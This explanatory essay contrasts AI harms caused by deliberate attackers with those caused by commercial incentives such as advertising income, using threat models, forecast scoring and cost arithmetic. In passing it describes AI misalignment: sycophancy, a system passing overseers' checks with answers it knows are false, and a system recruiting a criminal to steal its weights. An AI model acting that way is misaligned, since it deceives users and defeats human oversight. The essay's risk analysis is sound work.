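# AI harms from ordinary incentives rather than from feared attackers

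## Threat models and the kinds of culprit they name

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm because someone intends it, as a fraudster or a hostile government does, or because someone pursues another goal, such as advertising income, and hurts people in the process. Early public warnings about AI often focused on deliberate attackers such as propagandists, terrorists and foreign states. A rival view holds that ordinary business has done more of the damage since then and could continue to do so. The two views lead to different precautions, and people on both sides set out their reasoning as threat models.

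A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, why, by what steps, and how severe the harm would be. Threat models are common in computer security, where an engineer writes down who might break into a system, what they would want and how they would get in. The culprit is the person, organisation, system or arrangement that the modeller holds chiefly responsible for the harm.

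The word "threat" suggests an enemy, and some definitions of threat modelling explicitly include one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the rules that AI developers publish on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, quotes a definition of threat modelling as identifying "how different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to bring about a catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that some AI risks have no clear threat actor, and prefers the term "risk pathway modeling". The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), also avoids the older term, but only because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Microsoft's guidance on securing AI systems advises engineers to start with the assets they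 want to protect and consider attacks later, which leaves the culprit open for longer. If "threat model" is used broadly enough to include harms without an attacker, the culprit can be an advertising market as well as a spy.

### What the choice of culprit decides

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI developer Google DeepMind plans its safeguards by starting from possible culprits. The paper concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Analysts first describe plausible attackers and what they would do with a powerful model. They then work out how capable a model must be before the attack becomes realistic, and devise test tasks as proxies for that capability. If the model fails the tasks, the developer can argue that it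 needs no extra safeguards. If the model succeeds, the developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, monitors users, restricts access to vetted customers and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft.

Every later stage of a risk assessment depends on the threat model. A test of whether a novice could get help with a pathogen does not show whether the same model flatters lonely people into staying online. The same problem arises when the feared attacker is the AI itself. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety argument built around scheming by the AI and concludes that mundane unreliability could also cause severe harm.

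Attackers are also easier to specify than incentives. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines one class of outside attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with good attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. A security team can design defenses to match that description. The incentive to earn advertising income can't be specified by staff and budget, and a team that wanted to defend against it would have to start by examining the company's own finances.

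The choice of culprit also determines who is watched. For intentional harms, Chin lists identity checks on customers, detection and disruption of malicious users, stronger security for models, and controls like those governments apply to dual-use technology. These measures mostly direct attention at customers and intruders. For unintentional harms, Chin lists only better accountability, which directs attention at the firm, and analysis of why incidents happened.

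A developer that fears attackers pays for monitoring, and its honest users lose some privacy and convenience. Many harms from ordinary business are externalities, meaning they fall on people outside the transaction that causes them. If a website and an advertiser both profit from a misleading page, neither has much reason to spend money on preventing the reader's mistake until a law, a regulator or public anger gives them one.

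### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structural risk

For some years, most discussion of AI risk used two categories: misuse, where a person uses AI for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for adding a structural category, because the first two drew attention only to the last step before the harm. Shah and colleagues use four categories.

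In their scheme, misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Their example is a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure.

Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend or, more loosely, when it pursues aims its developer did not give it. For example, it might give human overseers a confident answer that passes their checks, even though it has the information to recognise the answer as false. "Knowingly" here covers any cause of the harm that lies within the model or its training and that the model could in principle predict, even if the model could not put it into words. Misalignment therefore includes sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, since training may have rewarded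 agreement.

The DeepMind paper defines a mistake as a short run of outputs that leads directly to harm the system did not know would follow. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Older writers called this an accident, but they used the term for misalignment as well. The narrower category is more useful for finding culprits, because better information or more testing would often prevent mistakes like the grid failure, while a system with the wrong aims could do more damage with better information.

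Structural risk is harm that arises from the interaction of many actors' incentives, so that changing one actor or system would not have prevented it. Shah and colleagues give its main drivers as "incentives, culture, etc." Their examples include AI companions that draw people away from human relationships, and a gradual transfer of political and economic responsibility to AI systems until people have lost control. Their paper leaves structural risks out of scope.

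The paper groups problems with similar remedies into four areas, which overlap and are not meant to be complete. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help steal its weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Incentives can contribute to problems in any of the four areas. Suppose engineers find that their training has made a chatbot flatter its users. This is misalignment, and they can correct the training. If the company then keeps the flattering version because customers return to it more often, its commercial incentive becomes a second cause of the harm, which better training methods will not remove.

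The labels also affect blame. In a forum discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, said that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another participant placed negligence between accident and misuse. Shah is right about what the word suggests, but its definition does not require that no one was at fault. Calling a harm structural means that reforming one company would not have prevented it, which can be true even when every company involved behaved badly.

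DeepMind's definition of misuse also leaves out harm from products built for abuse, because it covers only harm "against the intent of the developer". For example, a nudify app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, so a customer who does this to a classmate is using the app as its maker intended. Defining misuse as harm caused by a user who knowingly directs an AI system towards it, whatever the developer wanted, would include such cases.

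### Attackers and ordinary incentives

An attacker is a person or group that uses AI intending to cause someone loss or injury. An ordinary incentive is a reward for lawful or tolerated activity, such as advertising income, subscriptions, engagement (measured by clicks, viewing time and the like) or market share, which people pursue without wanting the harm that follows. Attackers and people following ordinary incentives may both be seeking money, so a financial motive alone doesn't distinguish them. A useful test is whether the actor would still get paid if the victim were unharmed.

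A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to persuade her father to transfer his savings is an attacker, even if he bears the family no ill will, because the father's loss is his income. A content farm, a site or network that mass-produces cheap material to earn advertising or sales income, does not profit from the harm itself. The advertiser pays for the visit whether the article is accurate or nonsense, so the farm earns nothing extra when a reader is misinformed.

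The seller of a nudify app is harder to classify. The seller collects subscriptions whether or not the people in the photographs suffer, which looks like an ordinary incentive. But the app might have few subscribers if nobody wanted to make such pictures without consent, so the seller's income depends indirectly on the abuse. The evidence that would decide a particular case includes how the seller advertises, how much of the use is abusive, and how the seller responds to complaints. Someone who markets an app for undressing classmates shares the customers' intent, unlike someone who sells a general image editor that a few customers abuse. Many sellers could fall somewhere between the two.

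The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, classifies scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as malicious use, separate from malfunctions and systemic risks. That label fits the users who commit these acts, but it is less informative about the suppliers, who decide which tools to offer and on what terms. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report also found that many tools for making harmful synthetic content cost little or nothing, need no skill and allow anonymous use.

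*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale AI risks by accountability. The categories depend on whether one group is mainly accountable for the technology, and whether that group expected it to have a large effect, expected harm, and intended the harm. Makers who expected harm without intending it fall under "willful indifference". The paper illustrates this with an imaginary company whose automated testing system finds that the company can win users by getting them to create problems for one another that only its tools can solve. Some employees object, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy.

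By the definitions above, that company still counts as a case of ordinary incentives, although it has every reason to know what it is doing. The reason to draw the line at intention rather than knowledge is that attackers and indifferent firms respond differently to prevention. An attacker who loses one method has reason to look for another, while an indifferent firm should drop a harmful practice once it stops being profitable. This difference is easy to overstate, since firms can also work to keep a practice profitable. Critch and Russell point to the oil and tobacco industries' record of obstructing regulation.

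*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classified 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. It defines "intentional" as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so the category would include both a terrorist and a platform that foresees harm to teenagers but carries on for the advertising income. The percentages also count risks listed in publications, without weighting them by likelihood or severity, so the even split is not evidence about whether attackers or incentives do more damage.

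Ordinary incentives also differ from structural risk. If a chatbot company harms its users to gain subscriptions, and those customers would otherwise have gone to safer rivals, reforming that company prevents the harm. The risk is structural when a competitor would have won the same customers in the same way.

### Scoring a forecast

The scoring rule splits an old warning into six parts: culprit, motive, act, harm, scale and date. Each part is compared with the record separately. The culprit then receives a single verdict, based on whether the one named in the warning matches whoever caused most of the harm from the technology.

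- **Right culprit:** the party named in the forecast caused most of the harm, by about the date given.
- **Right but late:** the named party caused most of it, but clearly after that date.
- **Mixed:** the named party caused a substantial share, and somebody the forecast left out caused a comparable one.
- **Wrong culprit:** most of the harm came from someone else.

If no harm has arrived, there is no culprit to judge and the verdict has to wait.

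The forecast and the record in this table are invented examples. The forecast is about voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a particular person's speech.

| Part | Invented forecast, made in 2020 | Invented record | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit | A hostile state | Criminal gangs | No |
| Motive | To shake confidence in the banks | Money | No |
| Act | Phoning bank customers in a relative's cloned voice | The same | Yes |
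| Harm | Victims empty their accounts | The same | Yes |
| Scale | Thousands of victims | Tens of thousands | Too low |
| Date | By the end of 2023 | During 2023 | Yes |

The verdict is "wrong culprit", even though the forecaster correctly predicted the act, the harm and the year. The gangs are attackers too, because they intended their victims' loss, so the verdict doesn't show that ordinary incentives were to blame. If the hostile state had carried out most of the calls, but only in 2026, the verdict would be "right but late". If the state and the gangs had each caused about half the losses, it would be "mixed". Counting victims can identify a different main culprit than adding up the money lost, so the scorer should choose the measure before looking at the results.

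Suppose the invented record also showed that all the gangs used one subscription voice-cloning service, which had stopped checking that speakers consented to being cloned because the check put customers off. The gangs would still be attackers, but the service's pursuit of subscriptions might deserve part of the blame. Its share would depend on how many of the calls a consent check would have stopped and whether rival services would have sold the gangs the same thing.

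A forecast can also get the culprit right and the harm wrong. Suppose analysts warned that content farms would use text generators to swing an election, but over the following years the farms used them to fill search results with worthless pages, and elections went on much as before. Anyone who acted on the warning would have watched the right businesses, but for signs of election interference, and might have relaxed after each quiet election. The voice-cloning forecast had the wrong culprit instead. A bank that believed it might still have taught customers to hang up and call back, which works equally well against spies and thieves, but an intelligence agency would have spent its effort looking for a foreign operation that did not exist.

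Real warnings are seldom as complete as the invented ones. Many contain only a claim that something "could" happen, with no date, so the passage of time can't show that they were wrong. Some may also prevent the harm they describe. If a warning leads the banks to block the calls in time, the record will show no culprit, and the forecast will look mistaken even though it was good.

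## The case for planning around deliberate attackers

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) set out the conclusions a year later. Its 26 authors worked at universities, think tanks, the AI developer OpenAI and elsewhere. They defined malicious use as any practice that aims to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

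They sorted the threats into three domains. Digital security concerns attacks on computer systems, such as automated hacking. Physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure, for instance with armed drones or hijacked vehicles. Political security concerns surveillance, propaganda and forgery that damage public debate or help a government suppress dissent.

In each domain, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. Their main example of expansion is spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message tailored to one victim. Ordinary phishing sends the same crude message to everybody and rarely works. Spear phishing works better, but somebody has to research each victim. Software that did the research would allow more people to attack, more often, and against victims who had not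 been worth the trouble. The new threats included imitation of a person's voice, drone swarms too large for human pilots to steer, and altered road signs that a driverless car would misread. They also expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and to exploit weaknesses in AI systems more often.

Brundage and colleagues illustrated these threats with short fictional scenarios. In one, an AI system picks model trains as the bait most likely to tempt a woman who manages a security robot, and when she opens a brochure for them, malware steals her password. In another, a criminal gang spreads ransomware, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data. In a third, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside joins the robots at a finance ministry, recognises the minister and kills her. In the last, a man writes angry posts and buys smoke bombs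 for a protest, and a police officer comes for him at work because a prediction system has flagged him. Brundage and colleagues said that these were not definitive forecasts, and they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. Concern about misuse still influenced company decisions. OpenAI cited it when limiting the release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, as Brundage, by then on its staff, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*.

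Commercial motives appear in the 2018 report, but mostly in passing. Brundage and colleagues noted that media companies' reliance on clickbait made them easy to manipulate, that targeted propaganda would extend existing advertising practices, and that platforms, as for-profit corporations, might need regulation to keep them acting in the public interest. They also noted that people whose data is leaked can seldom improve the security of the company that lost it. In most of these passages, businesses either have weaknesses that attackers exploit or need pressure to defend against attacks. The main exception is a warning that platforms could manipulate public opinion themselves.

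Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded harms that arise between actors without malice, such as rivals cutting corners on safety in a race, though they called these harms "real, important, and urgent". They explained that earlier work had paid more attention to unintentional harms such as algorithmic bias. So the report is not evidence that they thought attackers would do most of the damage, but a reader who used it as a general list of AI's dangers would have found few reasons to monitor an advertising market.

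### Intent and adaptation

Security engineers have long treated deliberate attacks and random faults as different problems. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which has to keep working despite random faults, with "Satan's computer", which has to keep working while an intelligent adversary tries to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time. If one of a water system's 1,000 valves would flood a town when opened, a random fault has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting that valve, but a saboteur who has read the plans would target it. Past accidents are therefore a poor guide to what a deliberate attack could do.

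The two problems also call for different spending. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) analyzes how a planner should divide a limited budget among several sites. A planner facing chance should concentrate the money where it has the most effect, while one facing a strategic enemy should spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

This argument is strongest for attackers who want the greatest possible destruction, but many do not. A fraudster, for example, wants a bank transfer, not the bank's collapse. The contrast with ordinary business still holds, though. A firm that tests thousands of page designs is searching for income, and it will settle on a harmful design only if the harm happens to increase that income.

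Attackers also respond to what defenders do. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how this can undermine a defense that looks sensible. In its example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can afford to cut that toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose the plan more likely to succeed would spend the whole budget on defending against B.

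Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he switches to A. Defending only against B saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Splitting the budget saves an average of (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000, because it also saves lives when he falls back on A. The analyst estimated the chances of success correctly but didn't account for what the attacker could learn.

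Computer criminals can easily research how to evade detection. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can submit many versions of a malicious program to a public scanning service, which runs more than 60 security tools on each, and keep whichever version goes undetected. Researchers had already built an AI system that learned to modify malware to evade detection.

An attacker's ability to adapt can also help the defender. If the attacker in Brown and Cox's example can research both plans, he will sometimes find that neither would work, and the chance of any attack falls from 100% to 72%. Defenders can therefore deter some attacks by letting attackers know how good the defences are, which wouldn't work against a natural hazard such as an earthquake.

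### Skill, labour and the reach of the law

Mass killing requires both motive and ability, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) argues that the same person has seldom had both. Its author, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the 2018 report and now heads the AI developer Anthropic. He argues that a person able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who would like to kill strangers lacks the training and discipline. AI could supply the missing ability by guiding an average person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support staff guide a customer. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and that the company tightened its safeguards under its own safety framework.

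The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway shows that the motive exists. Members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent in the hope of bringing about the end of the world, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) introduces malicious use with this attack. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, so the chance would rise a hundredfold if AI raised the number to three million.

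Strict proportionality requires newcomers to be as likely to attack as existing experts. Amodei thinks they would be more likely to, because long training no longer filters them. He considers the best objection to his view to be that few of them might act. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and takes months of patience. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists can be very patient, and that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". Still, he would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible. AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, including for state espionage, but he worries about them less because they are unlikely to kill as many people.

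Attackers are also harder to punish than firms. A company has an address, assets and managers whom a court can summon, so victims can sue it and regulators can fine it. Brundage and colleagues describe tracing a cyberattack to its source as notoriously difficult, and legal enforcement as particularly difficult across borders. A government that knows the culprit may keep quiet to protect its spies, or decline to punish an act it might want to commit itself. The threat of prosecution also does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die.

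Punishing attackers after an engineered epidemic would come too late to prevent the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection. If courts can restrain companies after the first injuries but nobody can reverse a pandemic, that is a good reason to spend scarce preventive effort on pandemics.

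A weakness in this case is that much of the prevention has to come from companies. Hendrycks and colleagues want the law to hold AI developers liable for damage, since developers are often best placed to reduce the risk, but the power to sue a company does little until someone uses it. Amodei describes filters that block answers about biological weapons and account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. No law obliges a company to keep such filters, and he fears that competitors will drop them to save money. If an attack then succeeded, the attacker would still be to blame, but a planner who studied only attackers would miss the reason it succeeded.

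### A rare attack against many small harms

People who plan around attackers can accept that ordinary business injures far more people in a normal year. Their case then rests on tail risk, the chance of a rare event severe enough to outweigh many common small harms.

Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary incentives cause 10,000 harms a year, each doing 1 unit of damage, for a total of 10,000 units. Suppose each year also brings a 0.1% chance of an attack that does 100 million units of damage. The attack's expected damage, its probability multiplied by the damage it would do, is 0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000 units a year. By this measure, the attack matters ten times as much as all the everyday harms combined, even though it doesn't happen in almost any year.

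A decade without an attack would not be reassuring either. If the chance of an attack were 0.1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 99% (0.999^10), compared with 100% if there were no danger. Someone who began the decade thinking these two possibilities equally likely should end it giving the 0.1% rate a probability of about 49.7%. A quiet decade is stronger evidence against much higher rates. If the chance were 20% a year, the chance of ten years without an attack would be only about 11%.

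| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected cost per year | Compared with everyday harms (10,000) | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 100 times as large | 90.4% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 10 times as large | 99.0% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | Equal | 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | One tenth | 99.99% |

The table also shows the main reply to the argument, which is that the conclusion depends on a probability and a loss that nobody has measured. The planner should worry mostly about the attacker if the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1%, but mostly about the everyday harms if it is 0.001%, and ten years of experience is hardly enough to distinguish between the two.

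The same arithmetic can justify preparing for any scenario if the imagined loss is large enough. A disaster that would cause a loss of a million billion units, with a one in a billion chance each year, has an expected annual cost of a million units. That is ten times the expected cost of the attack, so the planner would have to prepare for the imagined disaster instead. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI use "pseudo-quantification" to disguise speculation. They add that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions. Their objection also applies to any other unmeasured probability that a planner multiplies by an enormous loss.

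One answer is that these probabilities are large enough to take seriously. Critics often compare the tail-risk argument to Pascal's wager, the claim that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God worthwhile however unlikely God is to exist. The essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* accepts that some chances, such as one in ten billion, are too remote to act on. A risk of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 is far larger than that. A lower probability makes a precaution proportionally less worthwhile, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the precaution out of hand.

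*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes another flaw in the wager. Rival religions promise the same infinite reward for contrary beliefs, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over another. Planning against attackers has a milder version of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if governments respond to terrorism with intense surveillance and let only a few trusted parties control AI, they could make a lasting totalitarian regime more likely. The probability of that outcome is also unknown and the harm would also be enormous, so it belongs in the same calculation. This risk is a stronger objection to mass surveillance than to narrow measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

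Defenders of planning around attackers have also tried to replace invented numbers with estimates. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its estimates on historical cases, expert opinion and comparison with similar events. It considers AI that enables a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing the additional deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

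*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, that increase would add 1,200 expected deaths a year, a tenth of the other estimate. The two sources give similar changes in probability, and most of the gap comes from the assumed size of the epidemic, which is no better established. "Human-caused" could also include a laboratory accident, so part of the specialists' figure may not concern attackers.

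These are still opinions, but experiments can test parts of them. Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills, and forecasters predicted the results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, did better than the biosecurity and virology experts, which is a reason for caution about the specialists' 1.5%. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They also thought that a fivefold improvement in a future trial would go with a doubling of the risk. There is nothing comparable to test in Narayanan and Kapoor's alien invasion scenario. But a laboratory trial measures ability,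 so we can still only guess how many people would use it to kill.

Because an attacker's choice depends on things the defender does not know, Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of probabilities rather than a single number, and choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad. This suits an intelligent enemy better than a fixed 0.1%, which treats the attacker like a natural hazard. It does not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because somebody still has to decide which scenarios and probabilities to include, and a terrible enough scenario will dominate the result.

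A planner also has to estimate how much of each harm a precaution would prevent. In the invented example, a safeguard that cut the chance of the attack by 5% would prevent an expected 5,000 units of harm a year. A rule that stopped 60% of the everyday harms would prevent 6,000. If the two cost the same, the planner should choose the rule, even though the attack's expected harm is ten times as large.

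## The case that ordinary incentives do more of the damage

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Its announcement listed some malicious uses: misleading news articles, online impersonation, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI then and had since moved to Anthropic, revisited the list in his newsletter, Import AI, in June 2024. He wrote that everything on it had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out much later, and that the effects had so far been smaller than OpenAI expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models was probably one OpenAI had left out, "to generate low-grade content in response to economic incentives".

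Clark attributed this use to AI meeting existing incentives to make money online. He and his colleagues had asked themselves "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology", and had imagined an attacker with their own skills and budget. He thought the misuses on the list took so long to appear at scale because few such organisations exist, and most people who wanted to cheat or pester others could do little with a research model. Abuse spread once companies offered interfaces that anyone could use, such as ChatGPT. Clark saw the same pattern in synthetic images, where abuse rose after the image generator Stable Diffusion got simple front ends.

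The question was also limited to people who intend harm. Someone who had asked what the owner of a small website would do once articles cost almost nothing to produce might have thought of content farms, which take no ill will and very little skill to run.

OpenAI's list named misuses but mostly didn't say who would commit them, so only the attacker its staff had in mind can be scored. If Clark is right about the most disruptive use, the verdict is "wrong culprit", or "mixed" if the listed misuses together did comparable harm. He offered no measurements of either. It counts in his favour that he was admitting his own error, but junk on the web is easier to see than a good influence operation. His verdict also covers only the period up to June 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks.

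Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, made a similar mistake but is less sure why. In a 2021 essay that imagined each year up to 2026, he predicted a vast increase in AI propaganda from 2024 onwards. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed" on this. He used to think that governments, parties and companies had been slower to misuse the technology than he feared, but he now doubts that explanation. He thinks the effect could even be as large as he predicted, since the people who run bot farms do not publish their results. His case supports Clark's point about overestimated propaganda, but not the claim that commerce did more harm.

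### How technology changes what people have reason to do

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the general problem five years before Clark's retrospective, in the week OpenAI announced GPT-2. They objected to sorting every AI risk into misuse or accident, because a technology can also do harm by changing the choices people face, even when it works properly and nobody abuses it.

One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this pushed governments that were mostly acting defensively into a larger war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology can contribute to harm without being misused or malfunctioning.

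Existing incentives also influence how AI systems are designed. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

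The Uber crash does not fit the strict definition of a structural risk, however. Shah and colleagues exclude harms that a change to one system's safety controls would have prevented, and switching the brake back on would have prevented the crash. So an ordinary incentive can lead to a death that a single company could have prevented. Content farms come closer to meeting the definition. If a regulator closes one, the search traffic and advertising money are still there for the next.

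Zwetsloot and Dafoe show that incentives can cause harm that the older categories hide, but not that incentives cause more harm than attackers do. Anyone making that stronger claim needs a reason to expect the harm from incentives to be common and to go uncorrected.

### Why markets leave some harms uncorrected

Companies often have good commercial reasons to be careful, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from these. Customers who know how dangerous a product is will refuse to buy it or will pay less. A company that sells dangerous products also loses its reputation and risks lawsuits and stricter regulation. Askell and colleagues mostly treat firms as if they cared only about profit, but they call this a worst case and do not find it plausible. Many people who work at AI companies care about what their products do.

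These pressures weaken when the harm is an externality, because the injured person is not the customer. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault. A buyer has a strong reason to insist on working brakes, but a pedestrian the car might hit takes no part in the sale. With AI, even the customers can seldom judge how safe a complex model is.

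Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about general-purpose AI in terms of market failure. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. Legal liability may not correct this, because responsibility is divided among the model developer, the application builder, the business that deploys the application and the user. People outside a company also rarely see enough of its risk management to connect an injury with a particular design choice. This economic reasoning about what firms may do explains why harm could persist, but it doesn't estimate how much harm there is.

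An example with invented numbers shows how the harm arises. Suppose a publisher pays 1 cent to generate a web page with AI. The page earns 3 cents from advertising and wastes 5 cents' worth of readers' time. A million such pages cost $10,000 to make and bring in $30,000, so the publisher gains $20,000. The readers lose $50,000. Everyone together is $30,000 worse off. (This assumes that the advertisers got their money's worth. If the advertisements were useless too, the advertisers would lose another $30,000 and the total loss would double.)

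Now suppose the publisher had to pay a human writer $50 a page. A million pages would cost $50 million and still bring in only $30,000, so the publisher would not produce them. The publisher wants advertising income in both cases, but AI lowers the cost of producing the pages.

| | Human writer | AI | AI, with a 3-cent charge on each page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's cost per page | $50.00 | $0.01 | $0.04 |
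| Advertising income per page | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Publisher's gain or loss per page | −$49.97 | +$0.02 | −$0.01 |
| Pages published | None | 1,000,000 | None |
| Readers' total loss | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |

The last column shows why a planner who has identified an incentive may not need police work. Any charge above 2 cents a page makes the business unprofitable, so the publisher stops without anyone proving bad intent. A cut in advertising rates would do the same. But a charge on every AI-generated page would also stop useful ones, because a page that saved its readers 5 cents' worth of time could earn the same 3 cents. The advertiser pays for the visit either way.

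The readers lose more than the publisher gains, so in principle they could pay the publisher to stop. But if each page has a different reader, nobody will organise a million strangers over 5 cents each. Paying one publisher to stop would also encourage others to start.

Email spam is a real externality of this kind that economists have measured. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 lost for every dollar of revenue, compared with less than $2 in the invented example. The real ratio may be higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States and the revenue estimate covers the whole world. An earlier version of the paper put the ratio at three times that of car theft and at least 100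 times that of pollution from cars.

Much spam was illegal, some of it was fraud, and it did not need AI, so it is an imperfect example of AI harm from ordinary business. But it shows that an activity can earn very little and still cost other people a great deal if each attempt is almost free. It would take measurements of the web itself to tell whether AI-written pages have had effects on that scale.

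### Attackers and firms as links in one chain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives non-consensual intimate imagery as an example of both malicious use of AI and a typical market failure. It is a market failure because the price of a product that enables such images leaves out the harm to victims. Both descriptions are correct, since the harm depends on a person's decision to humiliate someone and on a company's decisions about how easy and cheap to make it.

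This suggests that the two cases can be joined, with attackers supplying the intent to do harm and commerce determining how much it costs to act on it. Clark's observation about simple interfaces fits this view, as does his estimate of costs. Training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019, and by his rough calculation it cost about $250 in 2024, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper computing. Abusers can benefit from this 200-fold fall in price even if nobody who helped bring it about intended abuse.

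Fraudulent advertising is an example of this chain. A fraudster designs the advertisement, but a platform sells the space and its software chooses who sees it. *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in an incident database kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), summarises internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to the entry, Meta's systems blocked an advertisement only when they rated it 95% certain to be fraudulent, and scams and other illegal advertisements brought in up to 10% of the company's annual revenue.

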